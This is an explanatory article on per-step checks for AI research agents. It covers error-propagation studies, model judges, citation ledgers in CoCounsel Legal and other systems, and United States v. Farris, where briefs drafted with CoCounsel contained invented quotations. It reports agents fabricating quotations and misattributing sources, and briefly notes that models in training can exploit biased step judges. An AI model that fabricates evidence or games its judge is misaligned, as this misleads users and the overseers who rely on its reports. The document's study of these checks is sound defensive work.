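# Per-step verification in AI agents: citation ledgers, reflection agents and checkpoints for user input

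## How errors build up over an agent's steps and what a check can do

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a browser. A step is a piece of work, such as a search, a tool call or a drafted paragraph, whose result later steps rely on. Long tasks take dozens or hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can pass unnoticed into the finished product. Per-step verification means checking intermediate results while the agent is still working, as well as the final output. The check may be a few lines of code that confirm a web address exists, a second model that reads a draft, or a person who approves the plan before the agent starts.

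### One question, from plan to delivery

Suppose a user asks an agent how much a congestion charge reduced traffic in one city and what the same charge would do in a second city. The agent in this example is a small version of what is usually called a deep research agent, which searches many sources and writes a long report with citations.

The agent plans to find the official evaluation, take the reduction in traffic from it, and apply that figure to the second city. The user meant traffic in the whole city, but the plan covers only the charging zone, so there is already an error before the first search. The search returns the evaluation and a press release from before the scheme opened. The evaluation gives a fall of 12% against the forecast for that year, but the agent records only the 12% in its notes. Its draft then states that a second city with 80,000 vehicles a day would have 9,600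 fewer than it has now. The multiplication is correct, but the draft wrongly treats the 12% as a fall from current traffic. The final version cites the press release for the claim about the first city, although the press release doesn't contain that number. Citing a real source for something it doesn't contain is called misattribution.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested each component of three open-source deep research systems separately. They sampled sentences from each component's output and checked whether each sentence followed from that component's input and kept the right citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the check failed for 22% of sentences from the planner, 71% from the researcher (which writes notes from search results) and 31% from the orchestrator (which assembles the report). Extracts from a single document failed only 4% of the time. Some errors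 reached the final report. In one case, a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator faithfully passed it on.

Even so, the tracing attributed 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator and 15% to the researcher. This is partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The method may also contribute, since it works backwards from the report and stops at the first component that fails, so it can miss earlier errors. The grading model's labels also matched those of human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

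Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. The original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a fifty-step run, that means an error at about step 9 and a visible symptom about 33 steps later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

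In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited six deep research agents on 100 tasks. They chose tasks that provoke errors, so the results are weak evidence of how often errors spread in general. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. But in the five systems whose plans they could read, fewer than 2% of planned actions relied on an earlier fabrication. A check early in the run may have few such errors to catch, though each has the most time to do harm.

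### What a check can get wrong

A gate is a check that an agent must pass before it may continue. It can be ordinary code or another model. A deterministic check is code that gives the same verdict every time on the same input. It can test whether the cited address appears in the log of pages the agent opened, or whether "12%" occurs in the text. A model judge is a language model that grades or verifies another model's work. It can handle questions that code cannot, such as whether the 12% is a fall from last year or from a forecast. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) uses "gate" only for checks in code, and stresses that such a check is repeatable but not necessarily right, since it passes any error its rule does not cover. For example, a search for "12%" would pass the error in the traffic agent's notes.

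Whoever designs a check also has to decide what counts as an error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test set for judges of agents' steps, has a neutral label for steps that are reasonable but bring little progress. A search that finds nothing useful fits this label, and a check that rejected every such search would stop the agent from exploring.

Two rates describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of errors that it catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct steps that it rejects. Either rate alone can mislead. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and planted single faults in correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The test set held 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, and the judges gave one verdict per run. A judge built on a model with 8 billion parameters caught 99% of the faulty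 runs but also flagged every clean one.

A 14-billion-parameter model did much better when it had the full log and was told to check each step. It then flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones. When it saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. Most of the gap came from faults that leave the reply unchanged. A model that sees only the request and reply can't tell these runs from clean ones, because the text is the same in both. When the model checked each step, it caught all 200 of these faults.

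The step judge was much weaker on the reply itself. Some of the planted faults were invented promises to the customer, written in four wordings. The step judge caught one wording every time, but caught only one of the 42 cases that used the other three. A rule checker in plain code caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, with no false alarms. These results all come from planted faults and small models. When the 14-billion-parameter model ran the desk itself, the rule checker found 13 bad runs, and in all of them the model had stopped too early. The reply-only judge caught 11 of these and the step judge caught 6. However, the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the rules, while the step judge flagged 4.

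### The arithmetic of fifty steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any single error spoils the report, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p* to the power *n*. At 98% per step, an agent gets all of ten steps right 82% of the time, and all of fifty steps right 36% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a model completes a task of length ln *s* / ln *p* with success rate *s*. At 98% per step, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps.

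Now add a check after every step that catches 80% of errors, and assume the agent repairs whatever the check catches. An error survives with probability 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the whole run succeeds with probability 0.996^50 = 0.818, or 82%. Fifty checked steps are about as safe as ten unchecked ones, and the length for an even chance rises from 34 steps to about 173. (Voting among several attempts at each step, as in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), attacks the same per-step error by another route.)

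A check on the finished report can hold back a bad report but, unlike step checks, does not improve it. Of 100 unchecked runs, about 64 contain an error. A final check with the same 80% detection rate rejects 51 of these and accepts the other 13 along with the 36 correct reports, so 26% of the 49 accepted reports are wrong. With step checks alone, the user receives all 100 reports, 18 of them wrong. With both kinds of check, the final check stops most of those 18.

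| Checks | Reports accepted per 100 runs | Share of accepted reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 64% |
| Final check only | 49 | 26% |
| Check after each step | 100 | 18% |
| Both | 85 | 4% |

Using only a final check also wastes work, which the last column doesn't show. The check rejects half the runs after all fifty steps are done, so an accepted report takes about two full runs. Step checks require repeating less than one step per run on average, plus running the fifty checks.

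That holds only if the check raises no false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the agent repeats about 2.5 correct steps per run (49 × 0.05). The check catches only 0.8 real errors per run, so three in four alarms are false. This hardly matters if repeating a step means one more search. But if the agent had to wait for a person at every alarm, only 8% of error-free runs would finish without interruption.

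In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) had a programming system look at the existing code before each phase of its work and run a check after it. Mean completion time rose from 24.0 to 37.2 minutes, and a model judge's quality score rose from 3.51 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. People in a small blind comparison did not see this improvement. Of 60 votes, 19 went to the version without the additions, 8 to the version with them, and 33 were ties.

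### Where the assumptions bend the result

Errors are not independent. If they cluster on hard tasks, more than 36% of runs succeed at the same average accuracy, so the formula underestimates the success rate. It overestimates the rate if the 98% comes from short tasks and accuracy falls as the run goes on. Sinha and colleagues saw such a fall in a simple task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total. When they planted wrong answers in a model's earlier turns, its later accuracy dropped further. This happened even with larger models, but not with Qwen3 models that reason before answering.

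Of the figures in the table, the 4% relies most on the checks being independent, because it assumes that the final check misses different errors from the step checks. If it misses the same ones, the figure goes back to 18%. Mohammadi's results make some overlap likely. When the 14-billion-parameter judge voted three times on each run, the majority missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases all three votes missed the fault.

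Assuming that every error is fatal understates how often an unchecked agent succeeds, and so overstates the benefit of checking. In *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), agents working in browsers and desktop programs corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors tracked without help. If agents corrected half of all their errors, the 36% success rate would rise to 61%. Some other recovery rates are far lower. A small model in *ReflectPO* (2026) recovered from 19% of its erroneous steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents recovered from their first mistake about 76% of the time in software engineering and 16 to 18% of the time in computer use, and whether they had noticed the mistake made almost no difference. Definitions may explain part of the disagreement, since Duan and colleagues count an error as corrected once the agent gets past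 the local obstacle, even if the task later fails.

Research errors such as the lost forecast are probably among the harder ones to detect, because no tool returns an error message. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) covers similar silent mistakes in computer use. Without a hint, six models detected 20 to 38% of them, on average 9 to 42 steps late.

Assuming perfect repair, by contrast, overstates the benefit of the checks. If the agent properly fixed only half of what the check caught, the success rate with step checks would be 55% rather than 82%. In 31% of the runs in Wang and colleagues' sample, something flagged a problem but no response removed it. They studied only failures, so they would have missed most successful repairs, but the result does show that a problem can be flagged and still go unfixed. The 80% detection rate is also generous for a model judge. *Catching One in Five*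 (2026), a paper on judges of transaction agents in production, has a much lower rate in its title. At 20% detection, the success rate would be 45%.

### From training to running agents

The choice between judging results and judging steps comes from research on training. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that rewarding only final answers produced about as few wrong answers as feedback on the steps, but more of the correct solutions contained faulty reasoning (12.4% at best, against 3.8% with step feedback). *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that, on harder problems, a verifier trained on step labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. Step rewards have still not replaced outcome rewards, partly because a learned judge of steps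 can be biased and a model in training can learn to exploit it (*VeriGate*, 2026).

Three designs recur in working agents. One is the citation ledger, a record, kept during the run, of the sources an agent retrieved and the passages it read. It is a form of provenance, the history of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it since. With a ledger, code can check whether the agent opened a cited page and whether a quotation appears there. Hirsch and colleagues used the log of retrieved addresses to filter out citations that the systems had invented. It is harder to check whether a source supports a claim, which usually takes a model judge or a person. In Zhan and colleagues' audit, between 7% and 21% of claims, depending on the agent, cited a retrieved document that did not support them. A check against a ledger of addresses alone would pass all of these citations, as well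 as the traffic agent's press release.

A reflection agent is a model, or a role given to a model, that criticises work before the agent revises or delivers it. It could notice that the evaluation's 12% refers to a forecast, provided it receives the evaluation and not just the draft. Afoud and Wu add that the critic should be separate from the author, because a model that grades its own work has the same blind spots it had when writing, and that ordinary program logic should enforce the verdict so that the author cannot treat it as advice. The evidence left unused in Wang and colleagues' failed runs is a good argument for enforcing the verdict.

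A user checkpoint is a point at which the agent stops for a person to answer, edit or approve. Only the user knows whether "traffic in the city" meant the charging zone or the whole city, and asking before the first search wastes the least work. Taghavi and Bhavani's system stops for a person to approve the plan, but in their experiments the plan was approved automatically, so their results don't measure the effect of a person's input.

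Engineers also use "checkpoint" for a saved state from which a program can restart after a failure. Wang and colleagues use it in this sense, and judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. If the traffic agent were restored to the moment before its first search, it would still look for figures on the charging zone.

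## The citation ledger in Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sells an AI agent for lawyers called CoCounsel Legal. The agent searches court decisions and statutes in Westlaw and guides in its sister service, Practical Law, and drafts memos, contracts and briefs from what it finds. The term "citation ledger" comes from this product.

Thomson Reuters began selling the first version in August 2025. In *CoCounsel Legal*, Ramanathan (2026), president of the company's legal business, announced a rebuilt version on 20 April, initially as a beta test with a waiting list. The new version runs on Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents on Claude models. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), it went on general sale in the United States on 20 August.

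*If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (Colbert, 2026) describes several checks around the agent's research. The lawyer can follow the research step by step and refine it by answering questions. KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking whether a case or statute is still good law, flags cases that later courts have overruled in part and statutes that face amendment, while the ledger records sources. After the research, the Verify function, launched in February 2026, helps the lawyer compare the report with its sources. Another tool checks whole briefs, including an opponent's, for misstatements of law.

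### What the company has promised

The company's descriptions of the ledger differ in what they guarantee. In April, Artificial Lawyer's *Next Gen CoCounsel To Offer ‘Fiduciary-Grade’ Legal AI* quoted Ramanathan's announcement as saying that the ledger ensures "the agent can only cite what it actually retrieved". By 14 May, the announcement on the company's own site instead said that the ledger tracks every source the agent brings into context and "the specific passages it reads". The feature was called "citation integrity" in the April quotation and "link integrity" on the company's page. Colbert's post of 5 May adds that the ledger confirms that each source was "actually read and reviewed".

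These are promises of a restriction, a record and a confirmation. A restriction would stop the agent from citing a case that it remembered from training but never looked up. With only a record, that citation could still enter the draft, but someone could find it afterwards by comparing the draft with the ledger. One system could do both, so the descriptions don't contradict each other. But only the April wording rules out citing a source the agent never retrieved, and none of the three promises covers whether the source supports the claim.

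Verify handles that task, and Thomson Reuters has also described it in two ways. In May, Colbert wrote that Verify shows every assertion in a research report beside the relevant source passages, which leaves the lawyer to judge whether they support it. In the August launch announcement, the company wrote that Verify "checks whether" the cited authority supports specific assertions, which means the product makes that judgement. The company did not mention the ledger in that announcement, although it had told Artificial Lawyer in April that the ledger was already available and would become more extensive in the rebuilt version.

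Thomson Reuters calls the ledger "patent-pending", but there appears to be no published patent application for it, which would have to explain how it works. The US patent office usually keeps applications confidential for 18 months after filing, which may be why. The company has a public application from October 2024 on a related subject, listed in Prosecution Insights' *Retrieval-Augmented Content Generation for Legal Research* (2026). The application's two independent claims cover passing a search request, or the results of the search, to a language model that writes an answer. Neither involves recording passages or checking citations, and the examiner rejected all 19 claims at the first review.

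### Existing, retrieved, read and supporting

A citation can go wrong in four ways. The source may not exist, the agent may never have retrieved it, the agent may have retrieved it without reading the relevant passage, or the passage may not support the claim.

Whether a cited decision exists is the easiest thing to check in a closed library such as Westlaw, where code can look up every decision. Fabricated citations are still common in general. *Who Checks the Citations* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) counted more than 1,000 court filings that contain them.

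A model may correctly cite a famous case it remembers from training without opening it during the run. But nothing in the run would show that the case exists or supports the claim, and the model could just as easily have misremembered the holding. Requiring the agent to cite only sources it retrieved would at least make it look the case up.

A language model "reads" a passage when the surrounding program places it in the model's context, the text the model works from when it writes. The program can record exactly which passages it placed there, but not whether the model used them. A log can therefore show that a source was "read" in this limited sense, but showing that it was "reviewed" would require a further check, and Thomson Reuters has not described one.

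Even a perfect log of an agent's run doesn't establish that a source supports a claim, because support depends on what the two texts say. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's blog post republished by LLRX, recounts an example from a study of earlier legal tools. Researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a product of Thomson Reuters' rival LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case with a real citation, but someone else wrote the opinion. LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" at the time, and the answer fit that description in a narrow sense because the citation was real.

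In another answer, the same tool described the rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that overruled it. A service such as KeyCite could also miss this kind of error if it checked only the cited decision, because the overruling decision is good law. The warning is attached to *Arturo D.*, which the tool named but did not cite.

The law firm Steptoe similarly said of the rebuilt CoCounsel in mid-2026 that a link shows that a source exists, but the lawyer still has to check whether the source supports the sentence, remains good law and fits the case record.

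### Building a ledger from documented parts

CoCounsel Legal is a closed product, so outsiders can't inspect its ledger, but other developers have documented systems with the same purpose. These systems all depend on the model not fetching pages itself. The model writes a request, and the surrounding program fetches the page and returns the text. The program can therefore record each source before the model sees it, and the model needs no access to the record.

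NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* describes the simplest version, part of AI-Q, one of the research systems Hirsch and colleagues tested. Code intercepts every tool call during the research and adds the returned web addresses to a registry for that session. The code checks citations only after the report is finished. It compares each cited address with the registry, deletes any citation that has no match, logs the reason and renumbers the rest. It also removes shortened links and addresses that end in an ellipsis, since a reader can't tell where they lead.

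The comparison accepts an exact match and four looser ones. For example, a cut-off address passes if exactly one recorded address begins with it. A cited page also passes if its address is below a recorded address on the same site. These rules prevent good citations from being deleted because of a missing character or a changed parameter. They could also let an agent cite a report's annex after retrieving only the landing page.

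An address enters the registry when a search tool returns it, even if the agent never reads the page. The check covers whether a source exists and was retrieved, and is not designed to find a sentence that misstates its source. NVIDIA describes deleting the citation but not the sentence that relied on it, so a false sentence could stay in the report without a reference.

*Research activities* documents a stricter design in Bernstein, a program that schedules the work of AI agents. Each claim in a Bernstein research report needs at least one record with four fields: an identifier for the claim, an exact quotation from the source, the page's address or label, and a hash of the page. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one letter produces a different hash. Bernstein stores every page and its hash when it fetches the page. It rejects the whole report if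 any claim lacks a citation, has an empty quotation or cites a page that the run never fetched.

A web page may change after the agent reads it, even if the link still works, so Bernstein checks quotations against a stored copy. Months later, a reader can run a command offline that recomputes each page's hash and searches the stored text for the quotation. If someone has altered the copy, the command reports which claim is affected.

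Even so, the quotation may be too short to support the claim. In Bernstein's example, the claim is that version 3.13 of a piece of software "ships an optional free-threaded build", and the quoted evidence is only "free-threaded build". A page announcing that the developers had dropped the free-threaded build would contain the same words. A designer could require a longer quotation, but no minimum length guarantees that it supports the claim.

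A system can also require evidence from an agent before letting it finish a task. In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used an automated process to improve the software around an agent that works in a command-line terminal. For the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the process kept four changes, all of which set stricter evidence requirements for declaring a task finished. The success rate rose from 57% to 64% on the tasks used to choose the changes, and from 72% to 75% on a separate benchmark. However, the study did not measure citations, and it is easier to test whether a task is finished than whether a legal argument is supported.

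Some claims in a legal memo have no passage to quote. The evidence that no court in a circuit has adopted a rule, for example, is a set of searches that found nothing. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) handles a related problem in claims about an agent's own actions. Code checks only the events a claim cites to verify that a tool call happened, but checks all the recorded calls to verify that no such call happened. A legal ledger would likewise have to keep the searches and their results, including the empty ones. Even then, it could show only that the agent found no such case, and a lawyer would have to decide whether the searches were good enough.

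### One entry, from search to verdict

The traffic agent from the previous section shows how these parts fit together. Its search returns two addresses, one for the official evaluation of the congestion charge and one for the press release from before the scheme opened. The ledger records both, along with the search terms. The agent then opens only the evaluation. The program stores a copy of the page, computes its hash and records the passage it gives to the model: "Traffic in the charging zone was 12% below the forecast for the year."

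When the agent drafts a sentence, it has to submit the source and the exact words it relies on. Code first checks whether the source is among the pages the agent opened, then whether the words appear in the recorded passage. The table shows four attempts.

| Sentence in the draft | Evidence submitted | Code check | Does the source support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic in the zone fell by 12% | Press release: "12%" | Rejected, page never opened | No |
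| Traffic in the zone fell by 12% | Evaluation: "12% below the forecast" | Passed | No |
| Traffic in the zone was about an eighth lower than forecast | Evaluation: "12% below the forecast" | Passed | Yes |
| Traffic in the zone was about an eighth lower than forecast | Evaluation: "an eighth below the forecast" | Rejected, words not in passage | Yes, but the quotation is invented |

NVIDIA's address check would pass all four, since the search returned both addresses. The stricter check rejects the press release and the invented quotation. But it can't distinguish between the two sentences in the middle rows, because the agent submitted the same source and the same words for both. One sentence misreports a gap from a forecast as a fall over time, and the other is a fair paraphrase. A rule requiring the draft to repeat the source's wording would reject both and prevent the agent from summarising.

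So the ledger should mark both citations as undecided and send them to a model judge or a person, along with the stored passage. If the judge finds that the evaluation doesn't support the first sentence, the agent gets the sentence back with the reason and can rewrite it. The ledger then records the verdict and who or what gave it.

How much of the source the judge sees also matters. An exact quotation from a court decision may not reflect the court's ruling, because it may come from a dissent or from the court's summary of an argument it goes on to reject. A judge that sees only the quoted sentence would be unable to tell whether it reflects the ruling.

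Liu and colleagues tested how well models do this work in law. They planted citation errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs, and added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, most of which were wrong. An agent that ran GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and could search legal databases caught 84% of the citations that misrepresented what a case said. It took an average of 17 steps per excerpt.

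It also raised many false alarms. Its overall detection rate was 82.8%, and its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of flags that are right, was 60.5%. These figures imply that only about 48% of its flags were right. That share would be even smaller in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer.

The agent caught 82.6% of the quotations in which the researchers had replaced one or two words with synonyms. Ordinary code should do better if it has the full text, since any changed word breaks the match. But the code would have to allow for legal conventions, such as writing "[T]he" for the court's "the" when a quotation starts a sentence, or it would reject proper quotations. The agent did worst on wrong page numbers, catching only 18.2%, partly because page numbers are hard to obtain outside commercial databases. Thomson Reuters owns such a database, so its own checks should not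 have this problem.

A model that checks quotations without the source text can be nearly useless. Steptoe recounts *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a lawyer improved a brief with ChatGPT and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to look for errors, but the invented quotations remained. A California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated and sanctioned the lawyer $10,000. Steptoe advises retrieving the full text of every source and having a model, preferably a second one, check each quotation and statement against it. A ledger that stores passages makes this check easy to set up because the text is already there.

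### Why a log of actions is not a record of support

Engineers had standards for recording provenance long before AI agents. The best known is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. PROV describes a process as a set of entities (like a document or a draft), activities (like a search or a rewrite) and agents, which here means whoever or whatever was responsible. In PROV's terms, the traffic evaluation is an entity, and writing the report is an activity that used it to produce another entity, the draft.

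That description would be the same whether traffic in the draft had fallen by 12% or was 12% below the forecast. It is useful for other purposes, such as repeating the work or finding every report that relied on a document later found to be wrong. PROV-AGENT, an extension of the standard, adds the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents. This helps an engineer trace how an error passed from one agent to the next, but it still only records what happened.

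Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that research agents need a different kind of record, one that links each important claim to specific evidence and states how the two are related. If one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it, they want the record to keep both. They propose four measures for such a record: how many claims have links, whether the links are sound, whether conflicts are visible, and how much work an audit takes. They also want systems to test the links while the agent is writing, when it can still change course. This is a position paper, and it doesn't show how much these records would reduce errors.

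Their explanation of why retrieval is such weak evidence is convincing. Search systems often rank documents by similarity to the query. A search for the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom will return papers that mention both, including papers that found no effect. An agent that has already chosen a claim will therefore find sources that appear to support it. In law, a search for a rule may return the decision that adopted it, the dissent that criticized it and the later case that overruled it, because all three use much the same vocabulary.

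*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, makes the same distinction between what influenced an output and what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. The survey calls a link between a source and a claim a "candidate" link when content from the source flowed into the claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports it. The ledger in Ramanathan's announcement, which tracks sources and passages, would produce candidate links. Verify, as described in August, would turn some of them into support links.

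The survey also covers how each link came to be recorded. A model judge can wrongly decide that a source supports a claim, and in the ledger that verdict looks the same as a correct one, so the ledger should name the judge. KeyCite's links are different because they connect one legal source to another. KeyCite can warn a lawyer that a later court has rejected a case, but the warning doesn't depend on what the lawyer is citing the case for.

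### The evidence so far

Thomson Reuters tests CoCounsel with its own benchmark, CoCoBench. Alexander (2026), who works on the product's reliability, describes it in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*. The benchmark has hundreds of tasks written by lawyers, each with a request, supporting documents and a model answer. More than 100 legal experts contributed. In one task, a client has received an antitrust complaint and wants a memo on possible defences. The benchmark grades both the finished work and the citation record, which covers what the agent cited, where it found the source and whether the source supports the claim.

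Thomson Reuters published its first results in August. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced lawyers reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks, which would take a lawyer an estimated six hours each on average. The agent finished each task in under eight minutes. The reviewers judged its answer stronger than the expert's model answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

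These are the vendor's figures for its own product on its own test. They also provide little evidence about the ledger, because a reviewer may prefer an answer for its completeness or clarity even if some citations are weak. On the remaining 60% or so, CoCounsel's answers were no better than the expert's, but Alexander doesn't say how many were about as good and how many were worse.

Alexander's categories are more informative than the headline figures. The benchmark separates properly supported claims from claims with no citation, claims based on faulty reasoning, fabricated authorities and claims attributed to the wrong source. It also grades misattribution by degree, distinguishing a cited passage that partly supports a reasonable inference from a claim whose real support appears only in another case. Alexander considers misattribution potentially more dangerous than fabrication, because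 anyone who looks up a fabricated case will soon find that it doesn't exist. Alexander's August post doesn't give a rate for each category, which would show what kinds of error still get past the product's checks.

Independent evidence exists only for older products. In *Hallucination-Free?*, the study behind the Wilgarten example, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. By that definition, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest rate. It answered 42% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

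Both companies disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower rate. The researchers finished testing in April 2024, well before CoCounsel Legal existed. Their figures are therefore out of date, but they show that tools restricted to trusted legal databases produced many false statements about real sources.

Later tests have not covered the current product either. In February 2025, Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025) gave an earlier version an average score of 79.5% on four tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them, but none of the four was legal research. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Vals AI did test legal research that October, but Thomson Reuters did not take part. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found false quotations in briefs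 prepared with CoCounsel, but it ruled in early April 2026, before the rebuilt version was announced.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent test of the rebuilt CoCounsel Legal or its ledger. A useful test would run the same agent on the same questions with the ledger on and off, and have lawyers read every cited passage without knowing whether the ledger was on. That would show whether the ledger reduces misattribution or mainly removes citations to sources the agent never opened. Only Thomson Reuters can switch the ledger off, so an outside tester would need its cooperation.

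## United States v. Farris: real cases, invented quotations

Lawyers were filing briefs drafted with CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters announced the rebuilt version, and the Sixth Circuit described in detail what went wrong in two of them in *United States v. Farris* (2026). Three judges of the court, which hears federal appeals from Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, removed Steven N. Howe, the defence lawyer who had prepared the briefs, from the appeal. The briefs contained invented quotations and misstated what earlier cases had decided, although all the authorities he cited were real.

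John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky to drug offences. The trial judge found that he had played a leading role, which raised his offence level by two under the federal Sentencing Guidelines and exposed him to a longer sentence. Farris appealed against the increase, still represented by Howe, whom the trial court had appointed at public expense. Howe filed the principal brief on 21 October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026), and a reply brief before late February.

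The judges first suspected AI because the principal brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The file's metadata also listed "CoCounsel" as the author, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. The judges then found three quotations that were not in the cited sources. The first, supposedly from the Guidelines' official commentary, was that "mere presence or knowledge of the offense" doesn't make someone a participant. The second, attributed to *United States v. Washington* (2013), was that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". In the third, the court in *United States v. Anthony* (2002) had supposedly found "no evidence [the defendant] directed or supervised anyone else". The judges looked for similar wording in other authorities, in case Howe had mixed up his sources, and found none.

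The brief also misdescribed both cases. It cited *Washington* as a reversal of an increase like Farris's, but the Sixth Circuit had upheld the increase in that case. The court did set aside the increase in *Anthony*, but only because of a counting question under a different subsection, which was irrelevant to Farris. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded that he was a director and supervisor, so the invented quotation contradicted the facts of the case.

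### Howe's explanation and the court's ruling

On 23 February 2026, the court ordered Howe to explain who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. It also told him to supply a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority he had cited and to discuss any discrepancies.

Howe answered on 9 March. A staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, and Howe had then worked in the same file for six hours. They had repeated the process for the reply brief. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he was not familiar with it and had never used it this way for an appeal. No court or bar association had disciplined him in a 40-year career. Howe accepted that AI had produced the three quotations and took full responsibility for not adequately reviewing the draft.

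The judges held that lawyers must verify both the citations and the legal propositions they submit. This duty follows from the older duties of competence and candour, so it applies whatever tools a lawyer uses. The judges said this includes tools from "trusted legal technology providers", and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues of earlier products from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. Citing real cases was no excuse, because the false quotations and misleading arguments had still reached the court.

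The court also found that Howe had failed to supervise the AI's work properly, because he relied on "staff" to oversee it when he or another lawyer should have done so. It cited the professional rule on lawyers' responsibility for assistants who are not lawyers.

The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal and referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline. It also sent the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky Bar Association. In a separate order, it replaced him, locked his briefs and restarted the briefing. It did not fine him. The opinion left the question of Farris's sentence unresolved, so he had to wait longer for a decision.

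### Which checks would have caught the errors

For each of the brief's five false statements, the table shows the results of four checks that software could make. "Pass" means the check would have missed the error.

| Statement in the brief | Does the source exist? | Did the agent retrieve it? | Do the quoted words occur in it? | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines commentary: quotation on "mere presence" | Pass | Pass, once opened | Fail | Probably fail |
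| *Washington*: quotation on "simply facilitating" | Pass | Pass, once opened | Fail | Probably fail |
| *Anthony*: quotation on "no evidence" | Pass | Pass, once opened | Fail | Fail |
| *Washington*: the court reversed the increase | Pass | Pass, once opened | No quotation to check | Fail |
| *Anthony*: the court set the increase aside for lack of evidence | Pass | Pass, once opened | No quotation to check | Fail |

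Nobody has published a log of what CoCounsel retrieved for Howe. A rule limiting the model to retrieved sources would have given it the real text, which might have prevented the mistakes. But once the model had opened *Washington*, the rule would have allowed it to cite the case to support any claim.

A search for the quoted words would have caught all three invented quotations, and the two that the reply brief repeated. In the *Anthony* quotation, brackets present "the defendant" as the lawyer's own words, so code would have to search for the text on either side. Since April 2020, Thomson Reuters has sold a more flexible version of this check, Quick Check Quotation Analysis, which places each quotation in an uploaded brief beside the language of the cited case and highlights the differences (Thomson Reuters, 2020). The announcement describes comparisons with cases, so the tool might not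 have covered the quotation from the Guidelines commentary.

The misstated holdings are harder to catch, because a false description of a case need not quote anything. A brief can even be edited to pass a quotation check without becoming more accurate. Vice Chancellor Lori Will described an example in the Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026). Counsel had used a generative AI tool to revise a brief, and the opposing side pointed out false quotations and statements of law. The next day counsel filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. One cited a case about using company money for personal benefit as authority for a general principle about fiduciaries' financial interests that does not appear in the case. Counsel still insisted that the authorities were real and supported the arguments.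 The court later fined the lawyer but not his firm, as Bureau of AI reports in *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

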